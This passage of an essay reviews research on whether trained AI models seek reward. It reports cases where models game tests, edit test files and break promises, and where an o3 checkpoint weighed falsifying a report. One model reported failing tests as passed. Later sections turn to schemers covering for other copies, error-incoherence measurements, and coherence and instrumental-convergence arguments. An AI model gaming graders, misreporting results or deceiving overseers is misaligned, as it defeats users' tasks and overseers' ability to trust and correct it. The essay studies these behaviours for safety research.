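| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that its answers usually pass if the tests pass, it made a promise and broke it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same rate before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so those documents did not teach it to lie. The opposite belief made the model keep its word nine times out of ten. It is encouraging that the model could behave honestly, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Part of the change could have come from other effects of the training, however, because in the second copy's documents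 the leadership preferred finishing the task. In a second task, the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences, and the gap between the copies was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Testing the measure on known cases

A measure of hidden motives needs to be tested on models whose motives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, each version sided most with the party it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The team attributes this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

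They also tested two models that Redwood Research had separately trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by changing the test files. For the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in the grader's favour on list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86. For a version of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose only from 2 to 15. The difference matched Redwood's impression that the first model had absorbed the training more deeply.

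The result for gpt-oss-120b is the best evidence that the measure captures something general. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, and using list comprehensions doesn't help a model cheat. A model that had learned only to edit tests should have responded to the grader's coding preferences no more than before.

The evidence is limited because most of the tasks were short and the rise over training comes from one run of one model. Training on invented documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. A small gap could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not come to believe the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may recognize that the documents are invented.

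### Turner's reply

Before this study, people were already asking Turner whether the spread of reward hacking had refuted his 2022 argument. He replied that the term covers both specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to unit tests into the code, and reward optimisation, in which an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. His argument was about reward optimisation, and he holds that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming.

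Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also warns against taking a model's words at face value. A statement such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express a real desire for reward, but it might also be a loose way of talking about doing well, a repetition of what the model has read about AI, or a step towards some other goal.

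He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, because pretraining data includes claims that clever AI systems chase reward, and models may learn to model themselves that way. Still, he predicts that ordinary RL will not produce a reward optimiser by itself. He would be wrong if a system chose reward over completing its task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings and without special training to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

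The experiments on o3 do not meet this standard. The checkpoints adapted their work to what the grader seemed to reward, but they did not have to tamper with the grader. In the promise task, breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model was not choosing reward over the task. The odd-number case comes closer, since the model gave up what the user had asked for, but the transcript was hand-picked and the prompt described the grader.

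Turner and the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI can both be right, because they set different thresholds. But Turner's threshold is too high to be the only one that matters. A model that keeps its word only when it thinks the grader wants it to is a problem even if it never tampers with its reward function. The results also count against a broader reading of his 2022 argument, that trained agents are generally indifferent to what their graders think.

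### Exploiting a grader out of habit

A model can exploit a grader without any belief about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. If reward followed this behavior often enough, the basic training rule would strengthen it, just as the rule strengthened the needless spin. Such a model would cheat on tests in a familiar format and do nothing unusual elsewhere.

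Cheating learned in training does not always spread widely to other tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded exploits. They then tested it on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution cannot pass. Cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of short problems. It rose only slightly on a second set, drawn from real software projects, and on a third, made up mostly of written tasks.

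A general desire for reward should have shown up more widely, so the behavior looks more like a set of habits tied to particular tasks. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model could seek reward only in the kind of task where RL taught it to, and this model already cheated often on the third set. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

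An agent that knowingly uses an exploit does not necessarily want reward itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which agents took one. In 59.3 percent of these runs, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. In 42.7 percent, it had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. The agents were often aware of what they were doing, but an agent that thought it had found a clever solution would write much the same thing as one seeking a high score.

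Repeated failure may trigger the cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They compared the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story to extract a direction that represents a task going badly. When Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding problems, its activity along this direction rose over the ten turns before it tampered with a test, then fell sharply.

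They then subtracted the direction from the model's activity while it worked. On one problem, subtracting a moderate amount cut cheating from 97 to 39 percent. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating altogether, but only because the model could no longer detect that it was failing. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported a failed test as passed. On a second problem, adding the direction raised cheating from 41 to 87 percent.

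The pattern was different in gpt-oss-20b, where the same state was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. The Qwen result shows that the tendency to cheat can change a great deal while the grader stays the same, but even there it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. A model that seeks a passing score also has more reason to cheat once honest attempts have failed. An investigator could test for reward-seeking by telling the model convincingly that the tests no longer count, then checking whether it still tampers with them after the same number of failures.

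### Reward as an end or as a means

The gap between the two copies does not show why a model cares about its grader. A fitness-seeker will follow the grader's preferences because it wants a high score for its own sake, and a schemer will follow them to avoid modification, for as long as the grader has power over it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave this question open and count both as reward-seeking. At best, their measure separates these two from a kludge of habits that take no account of the grader.

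Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish an agent that wants only reward in the present episode from a schemer. The developers put the model in an isolated container, give it full control over its own training there, and truthfully tell it so. The reward-seeking agent should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to replace it afterwards. A schemer should decline, because being found out would prevent it from achieving its long-term goals.

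Reward-seekers and schemers may also behave differently when they have to check the work of another copy of themselves. A reward-seeker will probably report any wrongdoing it sees, since reporting earns it reward and the other copy's fate doesn't matter to it. A schemer might cover for the other copy because they share a long-term goal.

This test would not expose every fitness-seeker. Some might want developers to release them, whatever score that takes. Such an influence-seeker would refuse the offered reward, as a schemer would, even if it had no plans beyond its release. The test would also fail if the offer were honest but the model did not believe it. Models have reason to doubt such offers, because developers often test them with invented situations.

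If developers penalise every model that takes the reward in an honest test, a reward-seeker may learn that such offers are never genuine, or training may favour an influence-seeker that knows how to pass. Redwood Research therefore recommends keeping some good tests out of training, but warns that this may not be enough if other changes to training teach the model to avoid notice.

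## Failures that follow no stable aim

A warehouse robot might circle before one pick-up and not before the next, although nothing in the aisle has changed. If it had a goal, a habit or a belief about its grader, its behaviour should follow some pattern. When repeated attempts at the same task fail in a different way each time, the agent may have no stable aim.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the assumption, made in many arguments about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent system would consistently pursue one well-defined goal. People, for example, are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, he argued, they usually do something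 ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt, and are almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

To test it, he enlisted 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, including animals, famous people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described to them as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

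Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. He also suggested that clever entities may seem incoherent only because people can't follow their plans.

Commenters on the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that people may call something coherent because it is simple to describe. An oak tree seems coherent, but in a box with a lever that dispensed water, it would not pull the lever when it was dry. The apparent trade-off between cleverness and coordination among organisations could come from the way people choose examples. If organisations become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, the famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated in general.

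Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be very reassuring. One commenter observed that people could be far less coherent than amoebas and still kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down the drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this point by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples from 1 to 3 while the share falls from 80 to 50 percent, effectiveness rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

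### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the ratings with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias reflects how far the model's average result is from the right one, for instance because it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance reflects how much the attempts differ from one another. Together they make up the whole error:

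$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from differences between attempts.

For programming tasks, the error is the share of tests that the model's code fails. If $\bar y_j$ is the share of attempts that pass test $j$, a task with $T$ tests gives

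$$\text{bias}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} (1-\bar y_j)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \bar y_j(1-\bar y_j)$$

Suppose four tests check a program. A model that always passes the same two tests has an error of 0.5, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that passes each test at random half the time also has an error of 0.5. Its average result on each test is 0.5 below the target of 1, so bias² is 0.25. The other 0.25 is variance, which is half of the total error, so the model's error-incoherence is 0.5.

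| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same two tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 99% of the time at random | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes at random half the time scores only 0.5. A model that fails rarely and at random scores close to 1.

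For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a version based on probabilities. If $f(c)$ is the probability that one attempt gives to the correct answer $c$, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log f(c)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\log \bar f(c)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $\bar f$ is the average prediction, which the team obtained by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. Suppose that a question has two options, and that one attempt gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and the next gives it 0.1. The average prediction is then 0.5 for each option. The error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42.

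Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to models from separate training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead compared repeated attempts by the same model, so their measure can't show whether another training run would have produced a different goal. Their measure also differs from the coherence of an agent's preferences, which is whether those preferences can be described as maximising one utility function.

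### Thirty attempts at each question

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on the GPQA science set and on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On these two sets, they showed the model ten different selections of example questions and took three answers with each. They also asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so that a response could express uncertainty instead of being a single guess.

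The coding tasks were the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software. The team ran the whole set 30 times for each model and allowed up to 250 messages and an hour per problem. For the safety questions, the team asked models about matters such as their wish to survive. The models chose between set answers in one version and answered freely in another. The team converted each free answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely these lists varied. They could not measure bias in the free answers because there was no right answer to compare them with.

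Thirty attempts give stable averages over a whole set of questions, as the team confirmed by taking 100 attempts with o3-mini. They may not be enough for a single question, because a rare answer may appear only after many more attempts.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent with longer reasoning on science questions and with more actions on coding tasks. They sorted the questions by how much a model wrote on average before answering, then divided them into equal groups. In coding, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every attempt, although the team picked this example for its unusually high variance.

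Models also write more about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the team divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Dividing attempts at the coding tasks by number of actions gave the same result.

This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. One critic suggests that, for many questions, a short plausible argument can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. If so, longer attempts would vary more regardless of which model wrote them. A model that is uncertain about the answer might also write more and give different answers on different attempts.

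Only one experiment deliberately changed the length of the models' reasoning. Larger reasoning budgets on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign of an unsettled answer rather than its cause.

### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. The team compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

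On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with model size for Google's Gemma 3 but not for Meta's Llama 3. The critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on the other four of the five groups of questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error. The researchers take this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

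According to the critical post, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim. All the training examples headed for the correct point, so the networks had no other goal to learn. The variance also has a different meaning in this task, because each network always chose its most likely next token and its runs differed only because they started from different points. Larger networks imitated an optimiser more accurately in the experiment, but this is weak evidence about whether a language model learns goals or skills first.

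### Averaging over attempts

If errors vary at random, averaging answers should remove many of them. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. If bias² and variance both start at 0.25, averaging four attempts lowers variance to about 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

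Averaging several attempts works for answers to exam questions, but often not for actions in the world, because an agent may be unable to undo an action such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too, and suggest that larger reasoning budgets may work partly by letting a model find and correct its mistakes.

### From wrong answers to wrong goals

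Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The prediction relies on bias being a sign of misalignment and variance being a sign of confusion, but neither is a reliable sign.

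A model may choose the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time because it never learned the right one. That error is pure bias, but it doesn't reveal a misaligned goal. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent because its behavior never varies. A high share of variance doesn't show that a model would be bad at pursuing a goal either, because the share doesn't reflect how large the total error is. The critical post imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all its error is variance, yet it hardly ever goes wrong. A schemer that behaved well under test could also have a high share of variance, because the only errors measured would be its occasional slips.

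The choice of tasks also made a misaligned goal hard to find. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no important gap between what training rewarded and what people intended. They accept that where such a gap exists, the bias it causes could come to dominate as models improve, so they recommend relatively more research on faulty training objectives. OpenAI's boat is an example of such a gap.

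They also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its current state determines the next one, perhaps with some randomness. Among all such systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them. The critical post includes a counterargument written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train systems rather than picking them at random, and AI companies are working hard to train ones that can pursue long tasks reliably.

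Another critic objects that the score combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to check for a danger that one command would have revealed, or take everything into account and still choose badly. An investigator could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or prompt the agent to look for more information, and see which failures disappear. Failures that remain after both changes would be better evidence of a problem with the agent's values. The critic predicts, but has not shown, that lost instructions are the most common cause.

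A commenter on the critical post defended a weaker version of the inference. A capable agent with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the end of the level, so varied failures are some evidence against a wrong goal. The commenter thought it fair to call the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. This assessment is reasonable, but even the weaker inference has exceptions. An agent may vary its actions because its goal requires it, as a good poker player does by bluffing unpredictably.

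### The reply and the revised wording

One of the study's authors replied to the critical post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. People also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that go together within a single transcript, and the study examined neither. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

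The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues now report an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. They also now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where they earlier wrote "evidence". They describe their finding about long tasks as their most robust.

The new name describes the measurement better, but the revision keeps much of the larger argument. The paper still includes the measure-zero argument and still concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not match any stable goal.

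### Evidence from newer models

The models in the study were among the best available in the summer of 2025, but developers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have repeated the main measurement on the newer models, though two later studies examine related questions.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that a model's responses can vary for reasons other than incoherence. The prompt may be ambiguous, like the shutdown instructions in Palisade's experiments, so the model interprets it differently on different attempts. The model may also be indifferent between the options. When researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the answers varied, but GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time it was offered one.

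The team therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of this sorting:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that take position $k$. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives an effective number of positions. An even split between two positions counts as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2.

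Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 of a model's answers agreed on 71 to 94 percent of the questions, depending on the model, so every model sometimes contradicted itself even though the questions were chosen to prevent disagreement.

Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of example were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times when asked who it was, but a copy trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Another copy, trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" It had learned to mention Hitler in many settings rather than to play one consistent character. For two other fine-tuned models, researchers restored the original consistency by adding ordinary examples to the training data,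 though they ran only a few trials.

Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size in Hägele and colleagues' own data. Their new results do not overturn the finding about long reasoning, because their questions were short and did not require an agent to act. They say that their method doesn't prove that leading models are coherent. It is deliberately strict about what counts as a contradiction, so it can miss subtler inconsistencies.

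Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on longer tasks. They compared 15 models on two benchmarks and measured, among other things, whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently at the same task. If it succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness to small changes and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. This suggests that greater capability does not quickly remove variation between attempts, although the overall score doesn't measure that variation separately.

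An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time scores 0.96 for consistency here. If a single test decides success, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.99. The agent behaves very consistently, but almost all of its few errors are inconsistent. A claim that models are becoming more or less coherent therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

### A different aim in each attempt

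Comparing attempts doesn't reveal whether an agent has an aim during any one of them. Suppose a coding agent writes a perfect program in half of its attempts and deliberately fails all four tests in the other half. Each test passes half the time, so the agent's error and error-incoherence are both 0.5. These match the scores of the model that passes each test at random, even though the agent competently pursues a goal in every attempt.

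The early checkpoint from o3's training run may be a real example, since it broke its promise about the editing tool in only some attempts. But when it broke the promise, it used the tool to finish its work, which seems purposeful.

The commenter who defended the study doubted that an agent could choose its goals at random and remain effective, because an agent that forgot yesterday's goal and picked another today would keep undoing its own work. This is a serious problem for an agent whose task outlasts its memory, but less so for a language model that can access the whole attempt. Such a model can follow one goal to the end and start the next attempt with a different one.

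The two kinds of consistency can occur in any combination:

| | Similar outcome in every attempt | Outcome varies between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Steady aim within an attempt | An agent always heads for the corner of the maze, wherever the cheese is. | An agent writes good code in some attempts and sabotages it in others. |
| No steady aim within an attempt | A broken model gives the same answer to every question. | An agent changes direction repeatedly and ends up somewhere different each time. |

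If the warehouse robot delivers every parcel, it makes no error to divide into bias and variance, so error-incoherence would not help explain its circling. The investigator should instead restart the robot many times from the same situation and count how often it circles. If it circles only sometimes, its policy may give some probability to both circling and not circling, as it can when the reward ranks them equally.

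To look for an aim within a run, the investigator could use the crate test after the robot has begun to turn. If the robot completes the circle elsewhere, it probably has an aim in that run, even if it went straight to the parcel in the previous one. If it abandons the turn and does something unrelated, the investigator should repeat the interruption several times. A robot that does the same unrelated thing each time may have a second habit triggered by the crate, but if its reactions have nothing in common, inconsistency becomes a more likely explanation.

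## Whether more capable agents lose their arbitrary preferences

If the warehouse robot passes the crate test by finding open floor and completing its circle there before collecting the parcel, it seems to want the circle. One might still expect a more capable version to stop circling, because it would notice that the circle achieves nothing.

A better planner should take fewer arbitrary actions, meaning actions that serve nothing it pursues. But it can still have an arbitrary goal, one we can see no reason to have, because an agent doesn't need a reason for its goal in order to pursue it well. A very capable robot that wanted to drive in circles would save its battery for that and plan its route through the widest aisles.

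Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it does not establish which goals training tends to produce, or whether some become rarer as agents improve.

### The money pump

According to a well-known argument, greater capability should at least remove preferences that conflict with each other. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates this with an example from Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Suppose each taxi ride costs 1 unit, and the traveller starts with 10 units and will always pay to reach a city it prefers.

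| Ride | City | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | San Jose | 10 |
| First | San Francisco | 9 |
| Second | Oakland | 8 |
| Third | San Jose | 7 |

The traveller is back where it began, three units poorer, and would pay to go round again, which makes this a money pump. Riding in a circle is a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, staying at home would have left the traveller in the same city with more money.

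The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) to explain why we should think about advanced AI in terms of expected utility. If an agent isn't "running around in circles" or otherwise defeating itself, he argued, we can view its behaviour as maximising some utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the wider argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

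1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Even if this argument succeeds, an agent could still want almost anything. The traveller can escape the pump by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each reversal produces a different consistent ranking with a different favourite city. Similarly, suppose a circle takes the robot as long as 0.02 of a delivery, and the robot values a circle as much as 0.05 of a delivery. By its own standards, it then gains the equivalent of 0.03 of a delivery every time it circles. Nobody can pump it for money, and greater coherence would make it circle more reliably.

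### Thornley's objection

Thornley argues that the first premise is false because none of the theorems people cite for it says what it claims. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
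- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker exploits someone's inconsistent odds, restrict only an agent's beliefs.

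Money pumps might show that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that they do in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he finds compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and a version of independence. But Thornley points out that the pumps for the other axioms rely on completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg might not make you prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

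An agent with gaps in its preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose you hold the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album in exchange. You have no preference against the trade, so you might accept. You might then trade the album for the egg alone, which would leave you a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you had given up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He shows that the policy protects an agent from every such series of trades without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

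### Replies to Thornley

Some critics answered that the policy amounts to a change of preferences. An agent that will always choose the album over the egg from now on behaves as if it preferred the album, so its choices become more complete as it acts. This describes one run well, but another run might begin with different offers and lead the agent to settle on the egg instead. A utility function that covered both runs would have to depend on the agent's history as well as on what it ends up with, which would make it almost as flexible as the function that fits Shah's twitching robot.

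Shah replied to Thornley's post with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every possible switch between two situations. If nobody can drain its money through a cycle of switches, and it would pay to go from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Oakland, then it must demand payment to go from Oakland to San Jose. Otherwise it would lose money each time it went around the loop. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. As Shah had noted, the theorem also assumes that the agent has complete preferences, since it has a price for every switch.

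By the end they agreed on most of the substance. Shah thought earlier writers had left an assumption unstated, while Thornley thought they had made an error. Shah also held that coherence alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because one must first argue that the AI will have goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments for that, but they don't come from coherence.

Thornley is right about the premise as he states it. His objection does little to weaken the case against cyclic preferences, but it allows a capable agent to keep preferential gaps, and its choices within those gaps may depend on something arbitrary. This also makes it harder to interpret the result of offering an agent a small bribe to change its choice. An agent that ignores the bribe may have a strong preference, or a gap that the bribe is too small to close.

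The second premise is also open to question in practice. Training removes a cycle only if the cycle reduces reward, and most agents rarely meet anyone who offers the right trades in the right order. If a traveller loses three units in one episode out of a thousand, it loses an average of 0.003 units per episode. People have inconsistent preferences too, but they seldom go bankrupt this way, because they notice what is happening and refuse the next trade.

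### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a capable agent would do if its preferences were arbitrary. He imagines an agent called Sia who has randomly chosen desires but is otherwise perfectly rational. He finds that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later.

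The choices available later can affect which option Sia takes first. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a corridor with two rooms, and Sia's liking for each room is random and independent. Each room is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the corridor two times in three. Chance also affects what she chooses. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If her utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is her best option only 29 percent of the time, because its expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extremely high than a single random number.

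These tendencies can conflict. Gallow explains that an action followed by more choices is also less predictable, and he can't say in general which effect will be stronger. He finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has weak support at best.

The main objection is to how Gallow picks Sia's desires. He treats her desire for one possible world as independent of her desire for any other, but real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. A robot that likes circling in one aisle will probably like circling in the next, so a larger battery would help it in both. Gallow replies that critics who reject his way of choosing desires at random should propose another. This is a fair challenge to anyone who makes claims about "most goals", but training doesn't pick goals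 at random, so we can infer little from his result about the goals of a particular trained agent.

Sia's tendency to keep her desires matters most here, because an agent that protects its goals will also protect the pointless ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. But an agent that compares plans in advance by how well they serve its current goal will still give a low rank to a plan that abandons that goal, so it would tend to avoid changing goals even if doing so is not irrational.

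### What could happen to an impulse

A more capable agent might treat an impulse in several ways, because an impulse is not yet a goal. Suppose the robot turns whenever it sees a parcel, each turn takes two seconds, and it collects 500 parcels a day. The turns take almost 17 minutes a day. If the robot cares only about deliveries, and can notice the lost time and override its own reactions, it should stop turning.

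The agent might instead come to value the turn. People sometimes keep a ritual after they have forgotten its purpose, and would miss it if they gave it up. The coherence argument does not settle which of its dispositions an agent should treat as mistakes and which as part of what it wants. If the agent includes the turn among its goals, greater capability will help it preserve the turn.

The impulse might also survive because training never penalised it, or penalised it too weakly to remove it. A model can become much better at programming and still keep an odd phrase that no grader has penalised.

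Varying how much time or battery circling uses would help to tell these cases apart. A robot that values a circle at 0.05 of a delivery should circle when the time or battery used is worth 0.04 of a delivery and stop when it is worth 0.06. A robot with a leftover impulse should keep circling in both cases until someone retrains it. A robot that cares only about deliveries and can control the impulse should stop whenever it notices any loss of time or battery.

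Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the strange preferences that training leaves behind to last. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way doesn't give it the goal its developers intended. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They think a much more capable AI would pursue equally unexpected ends and would be able to reshape the world to suit those ends.

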